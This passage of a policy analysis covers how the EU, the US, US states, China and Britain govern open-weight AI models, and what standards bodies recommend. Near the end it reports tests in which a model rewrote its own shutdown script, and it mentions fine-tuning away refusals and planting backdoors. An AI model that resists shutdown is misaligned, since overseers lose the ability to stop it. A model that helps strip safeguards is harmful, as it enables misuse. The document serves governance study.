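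Providers of open-source models are exempt from three of the ordinary duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Exempt open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
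| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | No | No | Yes |

The Act's preamble justifies the exemption on the grounds that a developer that publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use has already made much of the relevant information public. Those materials don't show what data the developer used or how it respected copyright, so its duties on those two points remain.

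The exemption also makes enforcement harder. A qualifying developer outside the EU doesn't need a representative there, so the Commission may have nobody in the EU to contact about the model. The Commission also cannot demand technical documentation that the developer never had to write.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the conditions. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without payment. A licence fails if it allows only research, requires a separate commercial licence for some uses, or restricts companies above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so they fail. The developer may sell optional support but may not make people pay or watch advertisements to get the model.

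The guidelines do allow some safety measures. A developer may verify who its users are, and its licence may forbid uses that seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate and must not unfairly single out particular users. It is hard to say whether the licence for GLM-5.3 meets these conditions. It requires the largest companies, defined by revenue, to pass a security review before they sell access to the model. Z.ai could call the review a safety measure, but smaller companies are exempt from it.

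A release can therefore qualify as open source under the AI Act without meeting the accepted definition, which comes from the Open Source Initiative. The Act does not require the training code, and it allows some limits on use that the Initiative forbids.

### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

Under the EU AI Act, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once a developer has used more than 10^25 operations to train the model. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends. The Commission can therefore learn of a model while its developer can still decide not to publish the weights.

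A provider can argue that its model is less capable than the presumption suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. If the presumption stands or the Commission designates the model, an open-source licence no longer exempts the provider from any obligations. Outsiders can learn something about a model from its published weights, but publishing them does not test the model for dangerous capabilities or reduce those capabilities.

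One can estimate training compute with a standard approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the Act's threshold. Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. A model that uses 30 billion weights per token and is trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10^24 operations, so the Act does not presume that it has systemic risk, however well it performs. The Commission has to notice the model's capability and use its power to designate it as having systemic risk.

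The threshold also covers more models each year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 foundation models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Many of those will be far from the frontier by then. The Commission has the power and duty to adjust the threshold as technology changes.

### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

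Almost anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, and the Act does not say when that person becomes responsible for the result. The guidelines fill this gap. A modifier becomes the provider of the new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of when this happens, the Commission uses computing power:

operations used for the modification > 1/3 × operations used to train the original

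Suppose the original is the 100-billion-weight model above. A third of 1.2 × 10^25 is 4 × 10^24 operations. If a modifier trains all the weights, the formula gives these results:

| Modification | Tokens | Operations | Share of original | Becomes a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training away refusals | 1 million | 6 × 10^17 | 0.000005% | No |
| An attack as long as the largest in *Deep Ignorance* | 305 million | 1.8 × 10^20 | 0.0015% | No |
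| Adapting the model to a new language | 500 billion | 3 × 10^23 | 2.5% | No |
| Extensive retraining | 7 trillion | 4.2 × 10^24 | 35% | Yes |

If the modifier does not know how much computing power the original model took to train, the guidelines instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other.

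As the Commission intended, the rule exempts the many companies that adapt models for ordinary purposes. But it is a poor way to detect tampering. Fine-tuning on the scale of the attack in the second row can undo a safeguard, yet that attack would have to be about 22,000 times larger to reach the threshold. Removing refusals usually takes much less compute, so someone who strips a model's refusals and uploads the result to Hugging Face will almost never become a provider under this criterion.

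The Commission could still depart from this criterion, which the guidelines call indicative. The underlying test is whether the change is significant, and a lawyer could argue that even a small modification significantly changes a model's systemic risk if the model will then help with weapons. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

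A modifier that becomes a provider must document only its own changes and new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the modifier takes on all the duties that apply to models with systemic risk.

The guidelines make those who heavily modify a model responsible partly because the original provider could not reasonably foresee how so much retraining would change the risk. By the same reasoning, the original provider should account for smaller, foreseeable changes before publishing the weights, such as fine-tuning that removes refusals with little compute. On this reading, a provider that tests only the unmodified model has not properly assessed the systemic risk of an open-weight release.

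### What the Code of Practice asks of open-weight developers

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for providers in general, and its chapter on safety and security is for those whose models have systemic risk. A provider that does not sign must show compliance by other means. According to the guidelines, it may also receive more requests for information and access to its models.

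Signatories to the safety chapter write down how they will assess and limit systemic risks. They also report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the rules. Their safeguards against attacks such as fine-tuning must be robust enough for the way they plan to release the model. They must also protect the weights from theft until they publish them.

Özcan and colleagues note that the Code acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release. It encourages developers to concentrate instead on safeguards before release, clear documentation and informing downstream users of the risks. Most of the developer's work therefore comes before release, the only stage when it has full control of the model.

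The robustness requirement is hard to apply because experiments have found no safeguard that withstands every affordable attack. Read strictly, it would stop a developer from publishing any model that is safe only because it refuses dangerous requests. A looser reading would let the developer choose a weak attack and report that the safeguard survived it. The Code does not specify the attack budget a safeguard must withstand, so two signatories can reach different conclusions about equally fragile models.

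### What the Commission can enforce after publication

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until they became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released gpt-oss a few days after the cut-off, so it had no grace period for that model.

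| Power | What it can achieve once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Request information | The provider may have to disclose training details and test results that the weights do not show |
| Evaluate the model | Officials can download the model and test it, including after modification |
| Require the provider to reduce a risk, or withdraw or recall the model | The provider can change its hosted version, publish a corrected file and delete its own uploads; existing copies stay |
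| Impose a fine | The provider pays, which may deter it and others from another careless release |

Open weights weaken the Commission's power to recall a model more than any of its other powers. The only power they make easier to use is testing, because the Commission can obtain the model without the provider's cooperation.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. A company with a turnover of €50 million could be fined 30% of it. But a fine has little effect on a developer with no assets or customers in the EU. The Commission has more influence over a foreign company that also sells hosted access there.

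A developer can avoid becoming a provider by clearly excluding the EU from its release. Under the guidelines, a company that then builds the model into a product sold in the EU becomes the model's provider. The authorities can therefore hold someone responsible for the product, though not for copies that people run privately.

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments simplify compliance while keeping the Act's main provisions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (16 June 2026). The Council, which represents the member states, then approved the law, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Slovenian news report *Nova pravila za umetno inteligenco* confirms that the law has since taken effect.

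ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from a European research project, lists the main changes to the Act: later deadlines for some duties, lighter duties for smaller organisations, and new restrictions on AI that makes intimate deepfakes without consent or sexual images of children. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that these changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time to deal with its demanding rules for high-risk systems.

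The model rules still became enforceable in August 2026 despite the delays. The new restrictions on sexual images may matter more for open weights. A ban on the harmful application lets authorities pursue a company that sells a "nudifier" app, even if its image model falls below a computing threshold. The ban is much harder to enforce against someone who runs an image model at home.

### American policy since 2023

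President Biden's executive order of October 2023 singled out models trained with more than 10^26 operations for government scrutiny and commissioned the NTIA's report on open weights. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. That summer, Özcan and colleagues found that no enforceable federal framework specifically governed open-weight models, though developers could follow NIST's voluntary guidance.

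The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged open releases. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, notes that the plan valued them partly for geopolitical reasons. If foreign companies and universities build on American models, the United States gains influence over the technology they use.

A year later the most capable open-weight models were Chinese, and some officials considered restricting them. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) describes the proposals as retaliation against Chinese developers, who allegedly trained their models on American models' answers (distillation) without permission. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible, according to an article in Lawfare.

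Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open-weight models (Microsoft, 2026). They argue that open weights widen access to AI, encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. The signatories also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that run the models, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on.

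Anthropic, which competes with open-weight developers, denied wanting a ban. Its chief executive wrote that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good (Amodei, 2026, *Our position on open-weights models*). He is most worried about authoritarian governments building more powerful AI than the United States has. He pointed out that such a government could use its model whether or not it published the weights, so stopping American companies from using Chinese models would not remove that danger.

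In August 2026 the administration set up a voluntary safety review of new frontier models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the review exempts open-weight models made by American companies and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. MacCarthy believes the review also excludes Chinese open-weight models. Because the terms are secret, outsiders cannot check the exact scope or what the government does if a model fails.

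### Should the review include open weights?

MacCarthy argues that developers should still have to reduce their models' risks when they publish the weights. His main example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model. During a cybersecurity test, a testing company's faulty configuration let the model reach the internet, where it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. The exemption for open-weight models would then free 1.2 from a review that applies to hosted models such as 1.1.

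A government review of an open-weight model can test the model with its safeguards removed. The result would help the government decide whether to object before publication, while an objection can still have an effect. Opponents say such a review is pointless because people can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning, and that this is no reason to leave them out. That reply is weaker than the case for testing without safeguards, because providers of closed models can revoke such changes.

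MacCarthy also wants the government to be able to ban models that fail. He accepts that people could still find copies, but argues that a ban would still be useful, just as bans on other goods are. Most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to American law. A ban would drive the model underground and make it unattractive to ordinary users.

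Such a ban would work best against the largest models, because few people can run them without a cloud company, and worst against models small enough to run on a laptop. Foreign cloud companies can also host a banned model, so MacCarthy considers jurisdiction the real problem and wants the United States to cooperate with China. He would make access to the American market conditional on passing the review, partly to give China a reason to cooperate.

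In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) opposes a general ban on open weights and expects that it would leave the world using Chinese models, some with weaker safeguards. He recommends that the federal government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set criteria for performance and safety. He also recommends that agencies give preference to secure American models when they need ones they can host and adapt.

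The two proposals are compatible. A developer seeking the money would have to pass tests before publishing a model, and a government can withhold a payment more easily than recall a model. But payments influence only developers who want them, while MacCarthy's review would also cover developers who don't. Hedlin agrees that open-weight models will probably need their own safety rules.

### California and New York

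Two states have passed laws on frontier models, and neither exempts open weights. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the law, releasing a model includes letting others modify or copy it, so publishing the weights triggers the same duties as opening an API.

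New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. The act also applies to large developers regardless of how they release their models.

These laws regulate what the developer discloses. After a developer publishes a model's weights, a state can still fine the developer for lying about its tests or hiding an incident, but neither law gives the state a way to withdraw the weights. A developer may have trouble learning of incidents that happen on other people's computers. The laws' high thresholds exclude many smaller open-weight developers and nearly everyone who modifies a model.

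### What export controls can and cannot reach

Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods or technology to foreigners. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that these controls can still help after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right points in the supply chain.

| Point of control | What a government can do | Effect once the weights are public |
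|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Require a licence to sell them abroad | Slows the training of later models and limits who can run the largest ones |
| Rented computing power | Require cloud companies to refuse certain customers | Reaches people who rent, not those who own their hardware |
| Hosted access to a model | Require a licence for foreign users | None, since users can run their own copy |
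| Unpublished weights | Require a licence to send the file abroad | None, since anyone can download the file |

Government restrictions on a hosted model can end access for everyone. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. Khawam reports that Anthropic switched both models off for all customers worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. No government could cut off access to downloaded copies of GLM-5.2 in this way.

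American rules have long treated published information differently from secrets. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued controls on advanced chips and on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. *The open weight paradox* notes that the rule excluded weights that developers had made public. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

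The exclusion had a practical basis, since a licence cannot keep a file from foreigners once anyone can download it. It also created an odd incentive to publish, because a developer might have needed permission to send its weights to one foreign partner but needed none to release them to everyone.

A government could close this gap by requiring a licence before the first publication. An article in Just Security argues that developers would then have to check who their users are, which would destroy the openness of the release, and that the requirement would do little about misuse inside the United States. The licence would also bind only developers under American jurisdiction, and most leading open-weight models come from elsewhere.

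Such a licence might also conflict with the US First Amendment, which protects free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before publishing. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends building the constitutional protections into any licensing system anyway. These might include clear criteria, quick decisions and a right to go to court. A delay for testing would be easier to defend under such rules than an open-ended power to refuse permission.

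### China and Britain

China's main rules on generative AI date from 2023 and apply to both open and closed models. According to Özcan and colleagues, the rules deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing for unexpected capabilities. The rules govern services offered to the public in China, so an authority can act against a Chinese company whose chatbot breaks them, but they do little about someone abroad who downloads the weights. Chinese standards bodies have issued more specific guidance on open models, most of it voluntary.

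The Chinese government also has informal influence over its developers but has not yet settled how to use it. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, which some observers took as a promise that open releases would continue. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that in the same speech Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. The 2023 rules likewise give equal weight to development and security. Webster concludes that China has embraced open models without deciding how to balance these aims.

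Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, more definitely thinks that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain free to download. This had not changed by early November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a month after he wrote. The Chinese government could stop the next release by instructing a handful of companies, which is far easier than controlling copies afterwards.

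Britain has no law aimed at open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues expected an AI bill in 2025, but the government had not introduced one by December 2026. UK AISI can test a model and publish what it finds, as it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it has no legal power to delay a release or demand changes. Its influence depends on developers' cooperation and on how others use its results. General laws on hacking, fraud and abusive images still apply to people who misuse a model.

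### Open weights and national sovereignty

Many governments want open weights because of the same loss of control that worries regulators. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes a growing demand for "AI sovereignty", meaning a country's control over how AI is built, used and governed within its borders. Few countries can afford to train a leading model. An article in Just Security predicts that most governments, universities and start-ups will instead build on open models and adapt them to local languages and laws.

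A foreign hospital that relied on Claude Fable 5 lost access because of the American directive of June 2026. Had it been running an open-weight model on its own machines, neither the developer nor a foreign government could have switched the model off. Criminals benefit equally from the lack of a recall mechanism, but a law that created one would again let a developer or foreign government cut off the hospital's access.

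Open weights reduce a country's dependence on foreign AI suppliers but do not end it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that Europe would replace one dependency with another if it adopted Chinese open models uncritically. A country that builds on these models still relies on a foreign company for new versions and on foreign chips to run them. It may also inherit choices about censorship and safety that it would not have made.

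*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October 2026 by the American security think tank CNAS, links this concern to the possible end of open releases. If developers stop publishing, a country keeps the models it has downloaded, but these fall further behind with each new closed model. Governments that want lasting independence would then have to fund their own open models, alone or together. As developers, they would also need someone to check their testing and release decisions.

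The sovereignty argument is strongest for models that do useful public work without adding much danger. It is weaker for models that can break into well-defended networks, because publishing them gives hostile groups the same independence as friendly governments. In 2024, the NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* said that wide availability could strengthen ties with allies and developing countries, but that rival states could also use American models to improve their military and intelligence capabilities. For the most dangerous models, a government might instead negotiate guaranteed hosted access or receive the weights under contract. Both arrangements leave the government somewhat dependent on the supplier but keep the model out of general circulation.

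## What existing standards say about open-weight release

Laws on AI usually set goals, such as reducing systemic risk, and leave the methods to standards and guidance. Much of that guidance recommends measures such as monitoring users or withdrawing a faulty model, which a developer can't apply to copies that people have downloaded. Guidance is useful for open-weight models only if it takes this limit into account or is addressed to someone who still controls a copy.

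The documents also differ in force. ISO and IEC publish formal standards, and some European standards have legal effect. NIST and China's TC260 also issue voluntary guidance. Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote industry guidance, which is not a formal standard.

### NIST's draft on managing misuse

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) is NIST's guidance on the deliberate misuse of foundation models. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, released this second draft for public comment in January 2025. The institute cited three legal grounds for the work: the National AI Initiative Act, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and a national security memorandum of October 2024. President Trump rescinded the order the month the draft appeared, but the Act did not depend on the order, so NIST kept some legal basis for the work. The January 2025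 text is voluntary and unfinished, and a buyer who wrote it into a contract would be relying on wording that was still open for public comment.

The draft explicitly covers open weights. Its glossary counts public release of the weights as a "distribution channel", alongside API access, so its advice on monitoring distribution channels applies to both. It focuses on marginal risk and covers only models with at least tens of billions of parameters. Like the limit in the NTIA's report, this size limit excludes the smaller models people use to make sexual images of others without consent, even though the draft lists such images as a harm. A footnote does state that smaller, specialised models can also be misused.

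The U.S. AI Safety Institute's advice on testing suits open-weight developers well. It recommends fine-tuning a model and adjusting its prompts and software to get its best performance, then allowing for attackers who have more resources than the testers. It also recommends red-teaming, in which a team tries to defeat the safeguards as an attacker would. It advises developers to consider every level of access an attacker might have, from a limited API to the code and weights, and to find the lowest level at which the team succeeds.

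If the team succeeds only when it has the weights, the developer may be able to host the model safely but has a reason not to release them. If the team succeeds through the API, hosting is not a sufficient safeguard either. The developer should also consider how quickly it could fix a publicly disclosed flaw, which counts against open weights.

Before release, the developer records the level of access it plans to give and the risk that remains with safeguards in place. If it cannot manage that risk, it should change or delay the release. The institute suggests leaving a margin of safety in case the risk is higher than estimated, partly because attackers keep learning how to misuse a model after release. The margin should be larger when the possible harm is more severe or the estimate less certain. Both conditions can apply to an open-weight release. The draft gives no figure for the margin.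 An appendix suggests a staged release that starts with an API.

After release, developers depend more on other people. The institute advises them to monitor APIs and hosting platforms for misuse and to ask the companies that distribute their models to do the same. It also advises them to plan what they will learn from misuse when they cannot reduce access to a model. For published weights, it recommends setting up a channel for reporting misuse and working with hosting platforms against versions designed to make misuse easier.

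Some of the other advice, such as rolling back a faulty model, applies only to hosted models. A developer's promise not to close researchers' accounts adds nothing for an open-weight model, but a promise not to sue them is still useful.

Most of the draft's practices are for the original developer, though it also describes what parties such as cloud companies, platforms, modifiers and law enforcement can do. Modifiers can use the practices for developers as a starting point but are not required to.

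### ISO, IEC and IEEE-USA

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. The organisation must adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, monitor its systems, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An outside auditor can then certify the organisation. The standard has no requirements specific to published weights. It applies equally to a developer, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model and a bank that only uses an AI product.

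This generality is partly an advantage. Each organisation manages the systems within the scope it has defined, so a company that runs a downloaded model monitors its own copy, whether or not the original developer can see it. But the certificate covers the organisation's processes, not the danger of a particular model. A developer could hold one for its hosted service and also publish the same model's weights. A buyer who wanted to know how the developer had assessed that release would have to ask for the risk assessment.

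IEC 31010, a joint IEC and ISO standard from 2019, describes techniques for assessing risk in any field. In their framework for Concordia AI and Z.ai, Tse and colleagues use it to help review evidence, consult experts systematically and account for human and organisational factors. The standard makes no assumption about who controls an AI model, so the result of an assessment depends on the assessor's inputs.

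One technique it describes, layers of protection analysis, shows how much this matters. The assessor lists the independent barriers between a cause and a harm, and multiplies their chances of failing. Suppose that refusal training fails against 20% of harmful requests, filters miss 10% and account monitoring fails to stop 50%. For a hosted model, the share of harmful requests that succeed is:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1%

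A person who downloads the same model and runs it without filters faces only the refusals, so 20% of the requests succeed. If that person also trains the refusals away, every request succeeds. An assessor who used the hosted figure for an open release would understate the risk by a factor of 20 to 100. The hosted figure may itself be too low, because the barriers are not fully independent. A prompt that defeats the refusals may also get past the filter.

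IEEE-USA, the American public-policy arm of the engineers' association IEEE, published a position statement on open-weight models in November 2025. The statement gives the organisation's policy views and is not a technical standard. Tse and colleagues cite it for the views that openness allows other scientists to repeat research and check developers' claims, and that publishing the weights alone is enough to count as an open release. If a standard adopted this definition, developers could not avoid rules for open releases by withholding their code or data.

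### European standards and the presumption of conformity

Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission requests to support a law. For AI, JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the drafts, and national standards bodies comment and vote on them. Once the Commission checks a finished standard and lists it in the Official Journal, a company that applies it has a presumption of conformity, so an authority that doubts the company's product must show where the product falls short. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so following a standard on record-keeping does not help a company prove that its data are good enough.

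The Commission's 2023 request for AI standards covered high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but not the AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models. Following a standard written to that request therefore does not create a presumption that the developer of an open-weight model has met those duties, including the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. The Act also allows for harmonised standards on these duties, and lets providers rely on the Code of Practice until such a standard exists.

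The standards for high-risk systems can still affect open-weight models indirectly. Suppose a recruitment company downloads a Qwen model and builds it into a tool for ranking applicants. As the provider of a high-risk system, the company must design the tool to keep logs and allow human oversight, and must monitor its performance after sale. These duties assume that someone controls the system, which is reasonable here because the company controls its own product, even though Alibaba, which made the model, does not.

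The company may still lack information that only Alibaba has, such as what was in the training data. If customers run the tool on their own machines, the company may also need a contract that gives it the right to see their logs.

### What each version of China's TC260 framework adds

TC260, the Chinese committee that drafts cybersecurity standards, has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The framework does not bind developers, but its contents can quickly become standards. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that TC260 drafted a plan for the necessary standards four months after version 1.0, and that some standards on labelling AI-generated content had taken effect by the following autumn.

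Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0, from September 2025, as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights. It covers flaws that spread from a base model into products built on it, and criminals who use open models to train malicious ones. They found its technical response unsatisfying because it only calls for better assessment of how flaws spread.

Other measures in version 2.0 matter for open weights, though TC260 did not single them out for that purpose. Version 2.0 recommends keeping sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of the training data, one of the few measures that still have an effect after publication. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists others, including kill switches, rollback to an earlier version of the model, and logging and watermarking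 during operation, but only whoever is running the model can use these.

Version 2.0 also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. According to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, the level depends on how capable the AI is, where people use it and on what scale. A developer about to publish weights can measure only capability, because it does not know who will use the model or how many copies they will make. The grading therefore suits a company deploying a model better than a developer deciding whether to release one. TC260 soon invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading AI applications.

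Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework on 14 September 2026. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes the loss of control more precisely, warning that people can remove, weaken or bypass an open-source model's safeguards and that nobody can update or repair every copy. The same paragraph also treats closed models' safeguards as unreliable, because developers design them alone, under rules that outsiders find hard to audit and users cannot adjust.

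Version 3.0 also warns that attackers may alter a model's weights directly or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Anyone who downloads a model modified by an unknown party faces this risk. TC260 wants developers, service providers and users to have clearly separate responsibilities, but it calls promoting AI innovation the first priority.

It is less clear which version first advised open-source communities to set rules. Tse and colleagues attribute this advice to version 2.0, but their bibliography lists version 3.0. Geopolitechs includes open-source security among the governance measures in version 2.0, so the attribution to that version is plausible, and the advice may appear in both. Tse and colleagues say TC260 also wants developers and communities to tell users which security responsibilities come with a download and to specify prohibited uses. The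 advice does not conflict with Sheehan and Singer's criticism, which was about the technical measures.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a framework for open-weight models near the frontier. It accompanies a general framework that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory had issued in July. For models of intermediate risk, the general framework relies on checking users' identities, restricting API inputs and outputs, and overseeing where and how people deploy the model. A developer cannot enforce any of these measures on downloaded copies.

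Tse and colleagues therefore go through the general framework's six stages, from identifying risks to governing them, and look for steps that depend on the developer's control. For these steps, they rely instead on measures that the developer can take before release or others can take afterwards. They limit the framework to the most capable models to avoid burdening the rest of the open ecosystem.

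The framework is only advisory. Z.ai also has an interest in its content because Z.ai publishes the kind of model the framework covers, and its GLM-5.3 serves as an example of a staged release.

### Four dimensions for setting a threshold

The framework takes its red lines, which mark unacceptable outcomes, and its yellow lines, which give early warning, from the general framework. To judge how close an open-weight release comes to them, an assessor considers four dimensions:

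- Deployment environment (E) is the setting in which people run the model, including its purpose, the local law and any oversight.
- Threat source (T) is whoever or whatever could cause the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or a fault in the model.
- Enabling capability (C) is what the model can do that makes the harm possible. Abilities without which an attack would fail matter most.
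- Societal resilience (R) is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example because companies that make DNA check their orders for dangerous sequences.

One can summarise the rule as:

a release crosses the threshold if exposure(E, T, C) > R

The framework organises a judgement. It gives no units, and assessors must weigh the dimensions together, so two careful assessors could disagree about the same model. Under the rule, a release can also become acceptable as defences improve. But published weights reach every country at once, and a release that well-defended countries can absorb may be too dangerous for others. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society" but do not explain which society to use.

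They argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. More kinds of people can modify it, they can run it in more settings, and no provider stands between them and the model. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows the reasoning. Assume that harm rises in proportion to capability and that society can tolerate 10 units of it:

highest acceptable capability = tolerable harm ÷ share of misuse that the provider fails to stop

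If a provider stops 80% of misuse, a hosted model can have a capability of up to 50 (10 ÷ 0.2). With open weights, the provider stops nothing, and the limit is 10. If a careless provider stops only 20%, the limit is 12.5, barely higher than for open weights. So the case for a lower threshold for open weights depends on how well the provider would run the hosted model. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that higher limits for hosted models assume effective internal governance. They add that the limits for open models might rise if the community proves good at finding threats.

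An assessor using this approach has to avoid counting the same danger twice. The framework calls for measuring what a skilled attacker could get out of the weights, and also for a reduced limit on the capability of the model as released. If the original limit is 60 points on some test and tampering adds 15 points to a model's score, the assessor can compare the modified model with 60 or the unmodified model with 45. Comparing the modified model with 45 would count the 15 points twice. Lowering the limit further because nobody can monitor the copies would be legitimate, since that is a separate problem.

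### Three zones for the release decision

The assessment places a model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Remaining risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone strips the safeguards | Publish the weights, with documentation and a way to report problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take further measures | Release in stages, give access to vetted researchers, approve individual downloads, or host the model while evaluating it |
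| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release and assess the model again |

The yellow zone differs most from the general framework. A provider can release a hosted model of intermediate risk with filters and user checks, but for an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues recommend limiting access to the weights. Hosting the model protects better than letting approved users download the weights, because those users can share the file.

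The framework gives no measurable test for moving a model from yellow to green. A model does not become less capable while its developer hosts it, but the evidence about its risks, the strength of its safeguards, or society's defences can change, for example because software companies have fixed the flaws the model found. A developer could make the decision easier to check by stating in advance which of these must change, and by how much.

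If new evidence puts a published model in the red zone, the developer cannot suspend the release. Tse and colleagues then look to others, including platforms, those who modify the model and companies that build on it. They suggest that developers watch for abuse of similar hosted models, track derivatives on public sites and share warnings about incidents. These methods can reveal a kind of misuse, but they may not identify or stop the people responsible.

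They also want developers to disclose whether a model reasons at length before answering, and whether any safety monitor reads all of that reasoning or only the final answer. This helps people who run the model themselves, because they have to provide their own monitoring.

### Risks the framework leaves out

The framework covers misuse and accidents. Its accident risks include fine-tuning that unintentionally weakens safeguards, and flaws that spread from one popular model into many products. It leaves out systemic risks and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human control. Tse and colleagues omitted these because they found no substantial evidence that open weights make them worse than hosted release does. They say they will add them if such evidence appears.

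*DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Concordia AI found a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with the provider's filters active. People who download a model get something closer to the version without guardrails, so publishing the weights might roughly triple the rate of this behaviour (40 ÷ 12 ≈ 3.3). This is one test of one model, and people who run a copy can add their own filters, but the result suggests that some protection against loss of control sits on the provider's servers. TC260 also cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task.

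A second reason is that if a published model starts to behave dangerously, each person who runs a copy has to notice the problem and act. The red lines the framework adopts include loss of control, so a developer could still halt a release on those grounds, but it would have no guidance on how much publishing the weights adds to the danger.

### From guidance to company policy

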